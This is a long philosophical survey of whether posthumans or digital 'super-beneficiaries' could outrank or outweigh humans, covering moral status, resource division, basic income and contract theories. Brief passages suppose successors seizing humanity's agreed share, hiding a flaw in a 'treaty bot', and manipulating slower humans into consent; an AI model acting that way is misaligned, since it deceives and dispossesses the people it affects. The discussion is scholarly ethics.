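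McMahan's figures may not reflect a difference in moral status. He assumes that his supra-persons can have much more well-being than humans and live much longer, so saving 900 of them might be worth as much as saving 1,000 humans just because each would lose more by dying. The figures are also surprisingly modest, given that his supra-persons exceed humans by more than humans exceed the highest animals. He notes that most people would kill one chimpanzee if its organs could save one human. If the same gap in status separated humans from post-persons, saving one post-person would be enough to justify killing a human. Agar does expect large gaps, by analogy with how much the lessons in an advanced class differ from those in an intermediate one. But what people now do to animals, which Kagan calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", is a poor guide to what a difference in status permits.

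Digital minds would be hard to count even if every person had the same moral status. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and he thinks there may be no definite answer to how many people it is. If each copy counts, a mind that could split into a thousand would reach McMahan's figure by itself.

### Would wiser beings rank themselves above humans?

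Agar also gives a positive argument for post-persons, because removing obstacles doesn't show that they are likely. He says practical reasoning is like mathematics, where there is always more to know, and unlike English, which someone could in principle know completely. The small range of minds that humans have observed already includes three moral statuses: zero for rocks, a higher status for sentient non-persons such as sheep, and the status of persons. It would be surprising if the unlimited range above humans contained no fourth. Agar compares this with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which starts from a single inhabited planet, while he says his own argument starts from three cases.

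But each step between those cases has its own explanation. Michael Hauskeller, another critic, regards talk of moral status mostly as shorthand for differences in capacities that strike people as morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt it. Sheep can feel, and persons can also reason and answer for what they do. On this view, a fourth level would require another such difference, and the first three levels don't show that there is one. Such a difference also might not favour the more powerful being. Jesse Gray argues that radically enhanced beings would have a *lower* status than humans because they would be less vulnerable.

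Agar thinks humans should defer to wiser beings on this question. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999..., with endless nines, equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians say so. If sincere beings with far greater minds concluded that they had a higher moral status, humans should likewise believe them. Agar supports this with Michael Smith's theory that moral truths are what fully rational and fully informed people would agree on. Superintelligent beings would be closer to that ideal than humans are, though they wouldn't reach it.

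David Wasserman finds this faith in moral expertise extreme, even for someone who believes in moral truth. He points out that Smith appealed only to gradual agreement on questions such as slavery, the rights of workers and women, and democracy. Those examples may even count against Agar, because in each one people came to accept as equals those they had ranked below themselves, so a wiser being might well recognize fewer ranks. DeGrazia's post-persons, who are far wiser than humans, disagree about whether they have a higher status, and humans would have nobody to defer to until such beings agreed.

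Humans may be inclined to reject the idea of post-persons because it is unwelcome. McMahan is suspicious of any view on which humans and supra-persons share the highest status while every animal falls below it, which he calls "too congenial to be true". Douglas similarly argues that humans' wish not to be outranked is no evidence about whether they would be. A post-person who concluded that post-persons matter most would also be judging in its own favour, and its sincerity would not rule out bias, since people often sincerely believe flattering things about themselves.

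### Harming humans, wronging them, and creating post-persons

If post-persons are possible after all, three questions arise, which Buchanan distinguishes: would they harm mere persons, would the harm be wrongful, and should humans try to prevent them from coming into existence? Agar's answers are probably yes, no and yes.

Agar worries that post-persons could be morally justified in harming humans. McMahan's examples concern emergencies, in which someone must die to prevent a disaster. Agar adds "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. Humans kill monkeys, but not one another, for the sake of medical progress, and post-persons might be entitled to experiment on humans in the same way. As their recent ancestors, humans could be ideal subjects for research into post-persons' diseases. Humans might not share in the results. Researchers use monkeys to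 study Parkinson's disease, but nobody would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for the treatment.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects to Agar's comparison between how humans treat animals and how post-persons would treat humans. Agar assumes that post-persons never mistreat humans, but he draws his evidence from a world where humans constantly mistreat animals. Douglas thinks Agar should instead ask how animals would fare if people treated them only in morally justified ways. They might do quite well, especially if morality required people to compensate them for any harm. Buchanan thinks that post-persons who were morally as well as intellectually superior might solve many human problems and respect people's desire to run their own lives. He worries more about a transitional phase in which dangerously powerful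 beings are not yet good enough to be safe.

Humans could end up worse off without anyone having wronged them. Buchanan says they might only have lost privileges they never deserved. Agar agrees that humans would have no complaint against post-persons who justifiably sacrificed human interests, but he thinks they could complain about whoever created those post-persons. He compares this to climate change. If habitable land runs short, officials might share out what remains fairly, but people who lose their homes can still blame the earlier decisions that caused the shortage.

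Agar therefore argues against creating post-persons. He sees them as exceptionally needy, because once they exist their needs take precedence over human ones. But nobody has a duty to create them, and a being that never exists doesn't go without anything, so humans can avoid those needs by not creating post-persons. Agar doesn't claim to be certain that post-persons are possible or that they would harm humans, but he thinks a moderate probability is enough when the possible harm is so great. *The perils of post-persons* (2013) largely sides with him and expresses wonder at writers who look forward to their own obsolescence.

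Wasserman and Hauskeller doubt that it would be wrong to create such beings even if they had a higher status. Douglas explains how the harm to humans might be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer of a world with every sentient animal except persons. Adding persons would make the other animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that the observer should refuse to add them. This may not persuade people who think that the happiness a being would have is no reason to create it. Douglas also points out that an existing person might *become* a post-person and gain from the change, if she were still the same person afterwards. Agar's argument considers only the people who stay as they are, so it is most convincing when engineers build a new being from scratch, because nobody exists beforehand who could miss out on that gain.

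### What humans would keep

Agar's gloomiest predictions depend on why it is wrong to sacrifice a person for other people's benefit. He considers two explanations. The first is that persons can reason about what to do. They could still do so after post-persons arrived, so they would keep their protection. The second is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case humans would remain protected from one another but not from post-persons.

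Agar prefers the explanation that a being's protection depends on its rank, because beings of higher status already seem entitled to use those below them. For example, people feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys. But these cases fit just as well with the explanation that protection depends on having the kind of practical reason that makes someone a person. A monkey ranks below the experimenter and also lacks that kind of reason. Only a being that had practical reason and still ranked below someone else could separate the two explanations, and nobody has observed one. Agar's evidence therefore gives humans no reason to expect to lose the protection they have.

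McMahan's figures also combine two separate ideas. One is that sacrificing a post-person would be harder to justify than sacrificing a human, so that killing one might be permissible only if it saved 2,000 people. The other is that sacrificing a human would be easier to justify when post-persons were in danger, so that saving 900 of them would be enough. Someone can accept the first idea and reject the second. Post-persons would then have stronger protection than any human has now, but killing a human would still require saving a thousand others, whether they were humans or post-persons.

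Ron Sandler reaches a similar conclusion in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*. In his view, a being's status depends on its own capacities and relationships. Enhancing one person doesn't change the capacities of another, so unenhanced humans would keep their rights and dignity. One commenter objected that if most chickens became as capable as chimpanzees, the remaining chickens would keep their status but would come last whenever food was scarce. Sandler accepted this and compared it to population growth, which can leave each person with a smaller fair share without making anyone matter less. He added that it would be wrong to deliberately create a situation in which some beings had to be sacrificed for others, which puts his view fairly close to Agar's.

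Humans could therefore lose their first claim on resources and still be protected against being killed or used in experiments. In a severe shortage, though, they might need that first claim to survive.

### Dignity that doesn't rest on capacities

All of this assumes that greater capacities could in principle bring a higher moral status. DeGrazia tentatively prefers to give up levels of status. On his "Interests Model", every being that can feel has the same status, and differences in treatment depend on what each has at stake. This would rule out a superintelligence having a higher status than humans, but also humans having a higher status than mice. Douglas, who has some sympathy for the model, warns that it is less reassuring for humans than it seems, since a super-beneficiary (a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources) could still have the stronger claim.

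Another possibility is that humans have full status simply because they are human, a view familiar from the dispute over severe cognitive disability. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, raise several objections. The boundaries between species are blurred, and intelligent machines don't belong to any species. A chimpanzee whose genes had been edited to give it the mind of a ten-year-old child would deserve a child's status while still being a chimpanzee. These are good objections to the claim that *only* humans can have full status, but they don't refute the weaker claim that being human is enough, which is all humans would need to keep their status. Clarke and Savulescu also object that favouring one's own species looks like a prejudice, a charge that the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected.

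Religious accounts of dignity often don't depend on capacities. According to the book of Genesis, God created human beings in his own image. Some theologians have identified that image with human reason, which would make dignity depend on a capacity after all, but many believers think God gives dignity to everyone equally, including people who can't reason. A reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's essay took this view and objected to ranking beings: "One cannot grade what is given." The reader thought that Buddhism, Daoism and the African ethic of ubuntu, which holds that people are persons through other people, lead to the same conclusion. That is too simple, at least for ubuntu, because Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who draws on African ethics, makes full moral status depend on a capacity to take part in communal relationships.

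If God gives humans their dignity, a superintelligence couldn't take it away by being cleverer. A superintelligence that didn't believe in God would need another reason to respect that dignity, and believers would have to decide whether God might give the same dignity to a machine. They might even accept that God could make something greater than humans, as Christians have long believed he did with angels. Psalm 8, in the King James translation, places man "a little lower than the angels", and Thomas Aquinas thought that angels had far better intellects than humans. But he also thought that God sends angels to guard people, and he didn't conclude that they may use people for their own ends.

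## How much could humans claim if successors gained more from every resource?

Digital minds would need energy and hardware, so they would compete with people for resources. They could have the stronger claim, even without higher moral status, because they had more to gain. If a doctor's last dose of a medicine would give an old man another week of life or a young woman another forty years, most people think the woman should have it. The old man's position would be far worse if every later dose, meal and litre of fuel also did more good for somebody else.

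### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick used an extreme case of this kind against utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters", which gain enormously more well-being from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If the only aim is the greatest sum of well-being, everyone should go into "the monster's maw". Nozick found this unacceptable and took it as a reason to reject the theory. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times as good as the best human life. But he pointed out that a huge population could have the same effect, and nothing in principle limits its size.

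Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers could eventually build something like Nozick's utility monsters. They call such beings "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" could be an offensive name for a being with great needs or a wonderful life. A super-beneficiary need not be a super-patient, a being whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status.

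People who reject utilitarianism still face this problem. They may believe that nobody has a right to kill humans or seize their property to increase total welfare, but they still have to decide who should get state aid and who may use unowned resources. If they give any weight to how much each claimant would benefit, successors' greater gains weaken humans' claims.

### Nine ways to gain more

Shulman and Bostrom list nine paths to super-beneficiaries. Three of them matter on almost any theory of what makes a life go well:

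- **Copying.** Anyone with spare hardware can duplicate software quickly and exactly, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. A firm could also delete a mind and run the newest version in its place. Such minds might be mentally adult, able to live for centuries, and dead within days. If dying so early is a great loss, they would have a strong claim to the resources that would keep them running.
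- **Cost of living.** A digital mind needs no house, food or medicine, and hardware will probably become cheaper.
- **Speed.** Computer chips already run millions of times faster than neurons fire. A mind that lived through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year would, on this view, get a thousand years of life from it.

The other paths mostly depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, engineers could build successors without the hunger, boredom and tolerance that limit human enjoyment. More speculatively, they could make pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. The argument for this is evolutionary. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose every future chance to reproduce, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter matters as much per second to its reproduction. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the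 best pleasures, and engineers would not have to copy that imbalance.

If well-being means getting what one wants, a digital mind could want things that are very easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers refuse to count such odd desires, but a mind could also want friendship and knowledge and get both in a virtual world with few resources. Defining what it would mean for a mind to have stronger desires than any human is harder. In the standard mathematics of choice, doubling every number that represents a person's preferences changes none of that person's decisions, so the numbers can't be used to compare how strongly two people want something. A rule that gave every agent's preferences equal weight would avoid this problem, but it might give a thermostat as much weight as a person.

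On a third kind of theory, certain goods, such as knowledge, achievement and moral virtue, make a life better whatever the person feels about them. Digital minds could have more of each than humans do, and one might begin life with a perfect motivation to do right. Finally, digital minds could come in different sizes, and it is very unlikely that the human size produces the most well-being from a given amount of resources. A vast number of tiny minds would produce the most if well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, and a few giant minds would if it grows faster.

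David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, doubts several of these paths. A billion digital minds could produce more well-being than a million humans without producing more per kilowatt-hour, so copying doesn't by itself create super-beneficiaries. He sees little evidence that digital minds could live on few resources. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life if good lives need a balance of different goods. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, notes that not everyone agrees that a faster mind gets more well-being from a year.

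Shulman and Bostrom anticipate this sort of doubt and reply that having many paths makes it more likely that at least one will work. That reply is reasonable for doubts about a single path. But all nine paths require that machines can have well-being, so if they can't, all nine fail.

### What happens to an equal basic income

Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Those ten minds would live 120 months between them, so a month of human life would use as much energy as 120 months of digital life.

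A hypothetical country pays every resident the same basic income because machines have taken most of the jobs. Supporting a digital mind for a year costs one unit, and supporting a human costs 120. The country has a million humans and an annual budget of 120 million units, just enough to support them. Digital minds then arrive with an equal right to the payment.

| Digital minds | Equal income, in units | Share of a human's needs | Multiple of a digital mind's needs |
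|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100% | n/a |
| 1 million | 60 | 50% | 60 |
| 11 million | 10 | about 8% | 10 |
| 119 million | 1 | under 1% | 1 |

In the last row, the digital minds have just enough income to live on, while a human's yearly payment lasts three days. A bigger budget would only delay this. With ten times as much money, humans could live on an equal income until there were nine million digital minds. A digital population that started at one million and doubled every month would pass that number in the fourth month. Digital workers would also pay taxes, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that unrestricted copying could push wages down towards the cost of running a mind, leaving very little to tax.

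Mathers objects that equal status doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people call this unfair discrimination. A state could therefore pay each human 120 units and each digital mind one. This works as long as the money covers everybody. Once it runs out, the state has to choose between supporting one human and 120 digital minds, each of whom counts as much as the human. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman accept that beings of equal status may deserve different treatment, but still conclude that a universal basic income would need limits on copying. Elections in which each person has one vote would need them too, since anyone who could afford enough copies could win.

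Shulman and Bostrom suggest two principles for deciding whether such limits would discriminate against digital minds. Both apply to two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, they have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, they also have the same status if they differ only in how they came into existence. So an upload would have the same status as a biological person with the same mind, even if a technician had just made the upload.

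Limits on copying can satisfy both principles if humans would accept the same limits in the same position. Suppose people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would probably ration permits or make would-be parents set aside enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Applying these rules to digital minds would be no more prejudiced than applying them to humans. But the rules would have to come early, because limiting future copies does not provide for those that already exist.

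The principles protect less than their names suggest because they apply only to minds that are alike in function and experience. They don't settle how to treat a digital mind unlike a human one. Mathers points out that a person who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the substrate principle and still deny that any digital mind has interests.

### The 99.99% compromise

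Limits on copying would stop the number of claims from growing, but somebody would still have to divide the resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get everything.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get everything.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, which ranks outcomes by total well-being regardless of who has it, B is best and C is about 99.99% as good. Humans do best under A, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be at least 90% as desirable for them because digital minds would make the economy so much larger.

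If the economy had grown a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times the size of today's whole economy. Divided among the same number of people in the same proportions as now, that share would turn an income of $20,000 a year into $2 million. Under A, that person would have $20 billion.

The 90% figure therefore assumes that going from $2 million to $20 billion does a person little good. Mathers complains that the paper never spells out an argument for this assumption, which isn't obvious. If each tenfold rise in income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, C would give humans only a third of the gain they could have had, because $2 million is two tenfold steps above $20,000 and $20 billion is six. For C to give them 90% of it, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰. The figure is much easier to defend if human well-being levels off at some income. Mathers notes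 that Bostrom himself once doubted that it does, because future technology might offer humans new and very expensive ways to live better.

Even a third of the gain could be worth accepting, because humans would die under B. Suppose the supporters of A and of B are equally likely to get their way. On the total view, an even chance of B is worth roughly half as much as B, while C is worth nearly as much as B. Humans would exchange an even chance of losing everything for the certainty of being rich. C also suits people who are unsure which moral theory is right, because it protects against the total view being wrong and sacrifices almost nothing if that view is right.

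The 0.01% figure is arbitrary. Bostrom and Shulman later proposed several minimum shares, with decreasing confidence. They proposed that everybody should get at least a fantastically good life. Each person should perhaps also get a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for eight billion people comes to 0.0008% in total. Their most ambitious proposal would leave existing humanity in control of a significant fraction, such as 10%. That is a thousand times what humans get under C, and on the total view it would sacrifice a tenth of the possible value. Humans and super-beneficiaries may not want the same resources, though. On the total view, it doesn't matter where or when well-being occurs, so super-beneficiaries could take most of their share in distant galaxies and in the far future, and leave humans the places they already live in.

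### Keeping the bargain

C is attractive before anyone knows who will end up in charge. But once the super-beneficiaries are a large majority, they could still produce more well-being with the humans' 0.01% than the humans could. A majority that cared only about total well-being would have a reason to take that share, and on a simple utilitarian view it ought to let humanity die out if humans were no longer useful.

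They might also break the agreement in the ordinary course of politics. Bostrom and Shulman point out that wars, revolutions and seizures of property could be as frequent in digital time as they have been in human history. If a society has one such upheaval per century of its own time, and its members think a thousand times faster than humans, humans would see one about every five weeks, or 800 in an eighty-year lifetime. Even if humans were fairly likely to keep their share through any one upheaval, they could lose it within a year.

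One remedy is to build "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together, but the more capable party might hide a flaw in it that the other can't find. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one could inspect it. That would suit humans better, if they could design something strong enough to restrain minds far more capable than their own. They probably couldn't do so without help from AI, and they would need to know that they could trust that AI.

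Another approach Shulman and Bostrom suggest is to make sure that most digital minds live well and want to keep the agreement, including when they design the next generation. The agreement would then depend on the majority's own wishes, and humans wouldn't have to overpower anyone.

### Is it fair to build minds that will honour it?

Most people approve of parents teaching their children to respect their elders. Many would feel differently about parents who edited an embryo's genes so that the child could never want to cut the parents' pensions, since the child would have had no chance to argue back. If such editing is wrong, it may also be wrong to give digital minds a built-in wish to protect human property.

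Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between editing a child's genes and choosing a digital mind's goals. If parents don't edit a child's genes, chance determines them, but a programmer has no such default and must choose some goals. Also, an edited child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the added one and grow up guilty or frustrated, whereas engineers might be able to give a digital mind a preference for respecting humans that fits with everything else it wants and barely interferes with its life.

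The argument from the lack of a default is weaker than it looks, because having to choose something doesn't entitle a programmer to choose whatever benefits programmers. How much the new minds would have to give up seems more important. People already accept paying to protect minorities with expensive needs, among whom Shulman and Bostrom list the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Giving up 0.01% of the world's resources is a smaller burden than most taxes, and very different from being designed to enjoy servitude, like the workers Moravec imagined. Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent is a poor safeguard, and that people should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve of its own creation. By that standard, building minds that willingly leave humans a small share would be easier to justify than building minds that willingly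 accept a bad life.

### A share for humanity as a group

So far the case for a human share has rested on compromise. Hong asks whether the world would be better if humans kept a share, even if only well-being has value. Most theories that value only well-being imply that it would be worse. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. Replacing the human would multiply the well-being those resources support by a thousand, and each further replacement would improve the world until no humans were left.

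Giving priority to the worse off doesn't help the human. Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who has less. If we express this by valuing each life at the square root of its well-being, the human contributes √1 = 1 and the ten replacements contribute 10 × √100 = 100, so the exchange still looks like a great improvement.

Hong proposes "group prioritarianism", which gives priority to worse-off groups:

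O(X) = g(wₛ(xₛ)) + g(wₕ(xₕ))

O(X) is the overall goodness of a population X. Super-beneficiaries receive xₛ percent of all resources and humans receive xₕ percent, and the functions wₛ and wₕ convert those percentages into each group's total well-being. The function g rises ever more slowly, so extra well-being adds less to overall goodness when the group receiving it already has a lot.

Suppose g is the square root, and super-beneficiaries get a thousand times as much well-being as humans from each resource. The best division then maximises √(1000xₛ) + √xₕ, where xₛ and xₕ are the percentages of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and humans, and add up to 100. Super-beneficiaries receive a thousand times as much as humans, who get about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries are ten thousand times as efficient, humans get 0.01%, exactly as in the compromise.

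The match is a coincidence. Hong chose the square root for its simplicity, and under it humans' share keeps shrinking as super-beneficiaries become more efficient. If g were a logarithm instead, humans would get half of everything, however efficient super-beneficiaries were. So the formula justifies some share for humans, but the size of that share depends on the choice of g.

Groups also have to matter in their own right. Hong supports this with an example in which land could be used either for a reserve, giving a hundred polar bears five units of well-being each per year, or for a shopping mall, giving a thousand people one unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would save the bears. In a world of super-beneficiaries, humans would be in the bears' position. A critic could reply that people want to save the bears because they value the species or wild nature,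 rather than out of fairness to bears as a group.

The theory also leaves unclear what counts as a group. If everyone is a separate group, it turns back into ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds form one group, it becomes something like the total view. Splitting a group can even seem to improve the world. A population with 1,000 units of well-being scores √1000, or about 32. If slight persecution made its bald half a separate group, the two groups would score about 22 each, or 44 together. To avoid this result, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups can't be ranked against each other. Persecuting the bald would then make the world neither better nor worse, which Hong admits is unsavoury. Replacing humanity can still count as worse under the theory. Humans already exist, so a future in which they die out and one in which they survive beside super-beneficiaries contain the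 same two groups and can be ranked.

### Outweighed by insects

Humans already live among beings whose claims they could weigh in this way, such as the polar bears, and insects are far more numerous. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) review three recent books on the moral claims of animals and machines. They begin by assuming that a being deserves concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, and that many insects have at least a millionth of an average human's capacity. Many people would find both assumptions reasonable. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count as much as ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number alive.

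A parallel argument about AI relies on the capacity to deliberate rather than on adding up pleasures. If any being that can consciously deliberate about what to do as well as a human deserves rights at least equal to a human's, and AI systems will soon be able to do so, then they will deserve such rights too. There could be a great many of these systems, with interests opposed to human ones.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, reviewing Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* and Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, think neither book follows its arguments to their conclusions. Birch asks for precautions "proportionate" to the risk that an animal or machine can suffer, and would let citizens' panels decide what is proportionate. Human panels would hardly vote to demolish London to save the insects that die there. A panel that represented species by their numbers and likely capacity for experience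 might have a hundred members representing insects for each one representing humans. Sebo has defended what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that people should, other things being equal, choose a population of ants over a population of humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. He thinks humans might one day have to live mainly in the service of other beings, but for now he recommends policies that benefit both humans and other beings and still meet human needs. The reviewers ask why human needs should come first if the other beings' interests are so much greater.

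The two reviewers don't endorse the radical conclusion. They agree only that humans would deserve far less priority if certain widely held principles are true. One is tempted to accept the lower priority, while the other would rather change the principles. If the rivals were ants, most people would side with the second reviewer and say that humans come first because their minds are so much richer. But the same reason would favor a super-beneficiary over humans.

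## Why would far stronger beings owe anything to humans?

Weighing these claims assumes that the stronger party has a duty to respect the result. Between people of similar strength, part of the reason to respect others' claims is that victims can retaliate. Successors far stronger than humans would have little to fear from them, so a duty to humans would need some other basis.

Far stronger beings could owe humans a duty not to harm them or a duty to support them. A traveller who comes across a hermit in the woods must not burn down his hut, but a good argument against burning it may not show that she must also bring him food in winter.

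### Justice as a bargain

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described almost this situation in 1751. *Of Justice*, part of his second *Enquiry*, imagines creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume concludes that "the laws of humanity" would require people to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing, and would keep what they had only as long as people let them.

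Hume reasons that justice, including property, exists only because it is useful. If nature gave everyone unlimited food, dividing it up would be pointless, and after a shipwreck starving survivors may take whatever keeps them alive. Justice applies between these extremes, where goods are limited, people are only somewhat generous, and each side gains from the other's restraint. Since robbing creatures who couldn't resist would cause humans no inconvenience, rules against it would have no use and so no authority.

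That last step is doubtful. Hume usually requires justice to be useful to the public, and if the weak creatures belong to the public, a rule against robbing them would be very useful. He leaves them out of the public because he thinks a society requires some equality between its members, but that is close to assuming his conclusion.

The equality Hume requires is modest. It concerns the ability to make others feel one's resentment, as Annette Baier explains in *Hume on Resentment*, so humans who could still sabotage a few power stations might qualify. People also misjudge who is powerless. Hume writes that Europeans were tempted to imagine they stood as far above Native Americans as above animals, and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. Brian Barry (1989), in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, thinks Hume's theory explains conquest, slavery and the treatment of animals very well, as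 long as it isn't taken to justify them.

Modern contractarians turned Hume's idea into a theory of bargaining, in which rules are just if self-interested people would accept them because everyone gains from them. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, describes two people who will receive $100 if they agree on how to split it. Mary hardly cares about the money and Marty is desperate, so Mary can hold out for $75 and Marty does best to accept $25. A successor that could take the whole $100 without anyone's agreement would have no reason to bargain.

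David Gauthier, a leading contractarian, accepted what the theory implies for people with severe disabilities. He wrote that someone whose care costs more than they can ever produce is "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory". He made an exception for the elderly, who have already earned their care by working. Humans could claim the same exception because they built the first thinking machines and the economy that produced them. But it would cover only people who had contributed, and their great-grandchildren might never have done any useful work.

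Even a large group of unequal bargainers may fail to agree on very mild rules. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, imagines a hundred men who meet at random in pairs. Each can safely overpower anyone with a lower number, and a god enforces whatever agreements they sign. Somebody proposes banning attacks that hurt the victim a hundred times as much as they help the attacker. Without the ban, in a hundred meetings, Mr. 99 would gain 1 unit from each of 99 attacks and lose 100 in the one meeting where he was the victim, so he would be slightly better off if everyone obeyed it. But Mr. 100 has no reason to sign, and Mr. 99 gains nothing from an agreement that doesn't bind the only man who can hurt him. So Mr. 99 refuses too, then Mr. 98, and so on down to Mr. 2.

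Alexander calls this "a stupid result" and suggests that it might change if luck partly decided fights, or if weaker men could gang up. Neither would help humans much if all humans together posed no threat. A successor would have a better reason to sign if it expected to meet something stronger than itself. This is the idea behind the "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating inferiors as one hopes superiors will treat oneself.

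### What the weak could reasonably reject

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls partly followed Hume. He thought one of the circumstances that make justice possible is that people are similar enough in their powers that nobody can dominate the rest. But he denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice. He asked instead what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own talents or social position.

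Stark points out that the requirement of rough equality has no effect behind the veil of ignorance. Someone can't refuse an agreement because she is strong if she doesn't know that she is. Peter Carruthers notes in *Contractualism and Animals* that the veil also hides how intelligent each person is. If it also hid whether each chooser was human or posthuman, nobody would want rules that let posthumans take everything, because any chooser might turn out to be human.

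Barry considers extending the veil of ignorance to every animal that can feel, so that the parties negotiate without knowing their species. He doubts that it helps much to ask what rules we would want if we might be fleas. The exercise could be easier for posthumans, because some of them would remember being human.

Rawls later stopped mentioning equal ability, but he set severe disabilities aside and assumed that all citizens could cooperate fully throughout their lives. On Stark's reading, everyone who is a person in Kant's sense still has a claim to justice, and only the rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation is limited to those who contribute. Humans who produced nothing would then have claims of justice against their successors, but Rawls's principle that inequalities of wealth must benefit the worst off would not determine how much they could claim.

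T. M. Scanlon's account of morality doesn't rely on bargaining. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The strength of a person's objection depends on her reasons, whether or not she can retaliate. A human whom successors wanted to evict from the last habitable valley would have a very strong objection. Scanlon also compares objections one individual at a time, so a billion digital minds who each stood to gain a little couldn't combine their gains to outweigh hers. A single successor with even more at stake than she had might still outweigh it.

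In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still sees appeal in the idea that morality centres on justifying our actions to others, but says it may well have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from it. His theory covers beings whose attitudes respond to reasons, and Benjamin Elmore argues that this wrongly leaves out animals. Scanlon allows that trustees might speak for those who can't assess reasons themselves. Babies would need a trustee, but most adult humans would not, however slowly they thought.

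The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) surveys similar objections to the whole contract tradition from writers on disability. Some apply to obsolete humans better than others. Lawrence Becker thinks even a "tough crowd" of selfish bargainers would provide for disabled people, because they or those they love may well need the same help. This is a good argument among humans, but a digital mind has no reason to fear becoming a frail human. Eva Kittay objects that Rawls's productive citizens ignore the dependence found in every human life. Successors that began life as adults and never aged could reply that their own lives involved no such dependence.

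The argument in Nussbaum (2004), *Beyond the social contract*, is easier to apply to far stronger beings. Martha Nussbaum holds that a person's dignity doesn't depend on being productive, and that living together is worth something in itself. If that is right, nobody has to contribute anything to be owed justice, and it makes no difference whether the stronger party will ever need the same help.

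### Respect for slow reasoners

Some philosophers before Hume thought that right and wrong bind every being that can reason, even God, a view Hume reports and attacks in *Treatise III*. Immanuel Kant later gave the idea its most famous form. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that every rational being has dignity, a worth that nothing else can equal, and that nobody may treat such a being merely as a means. He meant to include non-humans, and thirty years earlier he had speculated that inhabitants of the outer planets might be so intelligent that Newton would seem like an ape to them.

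In one common reconstruction of Kant's argument, any agent that chooses a goal and takes itself to have good reason to pursue it is treating its own capacity for rational choice as valuable. The value of that capacity doesn't depend on whose it is, so the agent must also respect it in others. If the argument works, a successor that acts for reasons is bound by the same moral law as everyone else, and that law protects humans because they can choose their goals rationally too, though more slowly.

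A successor might value rational choice only at its own level, which reopens the dispute between Buchanan and DeGrazia over whether there is a moral status above personhood. A successor that valued its own goals but had never needed to value its power of choice would be harder to answer, because it would challenge the claim that every agent must value rational choice.

Kantian respect would be demanding in practice. Suppose a successor thinks a thousand times faster than a woman whose land it wants to buy, and she asks for a day to consider. For the successor, that day lasts nearly three years. It could do other work while it waited, so her slowness would hardly make it impossible to ask her. The successor would also have to avoid tricking her. If it could predict exactly which sentences would make her say yes, it could get her signature without giving her any real chance to decide.

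Kant's theory offers less support. He thought people must make others' happiness one of their aims, but left them considerable freedom over whom to help and how much. A successor that gave generously to one city and nothing to the next might still fulfill this duty.

### Concern for anything that can suffer

A less ambitious argument appeals to suffering rather than to bargains or rational dignity. Suffering is bad for whoever suffers it, and humans can suffer, so a being that can prevent their suffering has a reason to do so. In *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer defends the stronger principle that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, whatever their species. But Barry points out that people can condemn much of what they do to animals without accepting a principle that strong. When an animal's suffering is terrible and the human benefit is trivial, giving the animal's interests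 almost any weight is enough to condemn the treatment.

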